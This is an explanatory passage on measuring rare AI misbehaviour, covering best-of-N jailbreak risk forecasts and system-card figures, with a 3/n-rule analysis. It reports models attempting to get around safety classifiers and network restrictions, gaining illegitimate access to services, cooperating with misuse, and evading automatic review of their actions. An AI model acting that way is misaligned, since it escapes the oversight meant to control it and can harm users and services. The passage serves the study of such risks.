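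Forecasts can also extend to more attempts per request instead of more prompts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would produce a harmful output at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

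### Rates in system cards

Developers of frontier models have evidence from the models' everyday work that outside researchers lack, and they publish some of it in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. The monitoring flagged such behaviour in less than 0.01% of the completions it covered, about the same rate as for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In these cases, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

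At a rate just under 0.01%, a billion completions would include almost 100,000 such attempts. An agent also produces many completions in one task. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of such an attempt, about 1% of tasks with 100 completions would include at least one. The rate covers only the attempts the monitor caught, so the true rate is higher if the monitor misses some.

Unlike the StrongREJECT results, the figure is an average over ordinary work, so the rate could be much higher on some rare kind of prompt.

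Newer models do not always behave better. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in its automated audit, and was somewhat more likely to cooperate with misuse. Anthropic's monitoring again found rare cases of misbehaviour. In a separate statement about cybersecurity incidents, the company acknowledges that it is still difficult to reliably find the most concerning behaviours before release.

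OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by simulating its use on the company's internal coding tasks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's account of OpenAI's system card, the simulation covered more than 54,000 tasks. Astra got about half as many high-severity misalignment flags as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around an automatic review of its actions, whereas Sol did so 5% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in a change-log entry that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

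The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on Astra's true rate of evading the review. If all 54,000 tasks gave it an independent opportunity to do so, observing zero evasions puts the rate below about one in 18,000 tasks with 95% confidence, a large improvement on 5%. If only 1,000 of the tasks gave it a reason to evade the review, the same result would rule out only rates above about one in 330.
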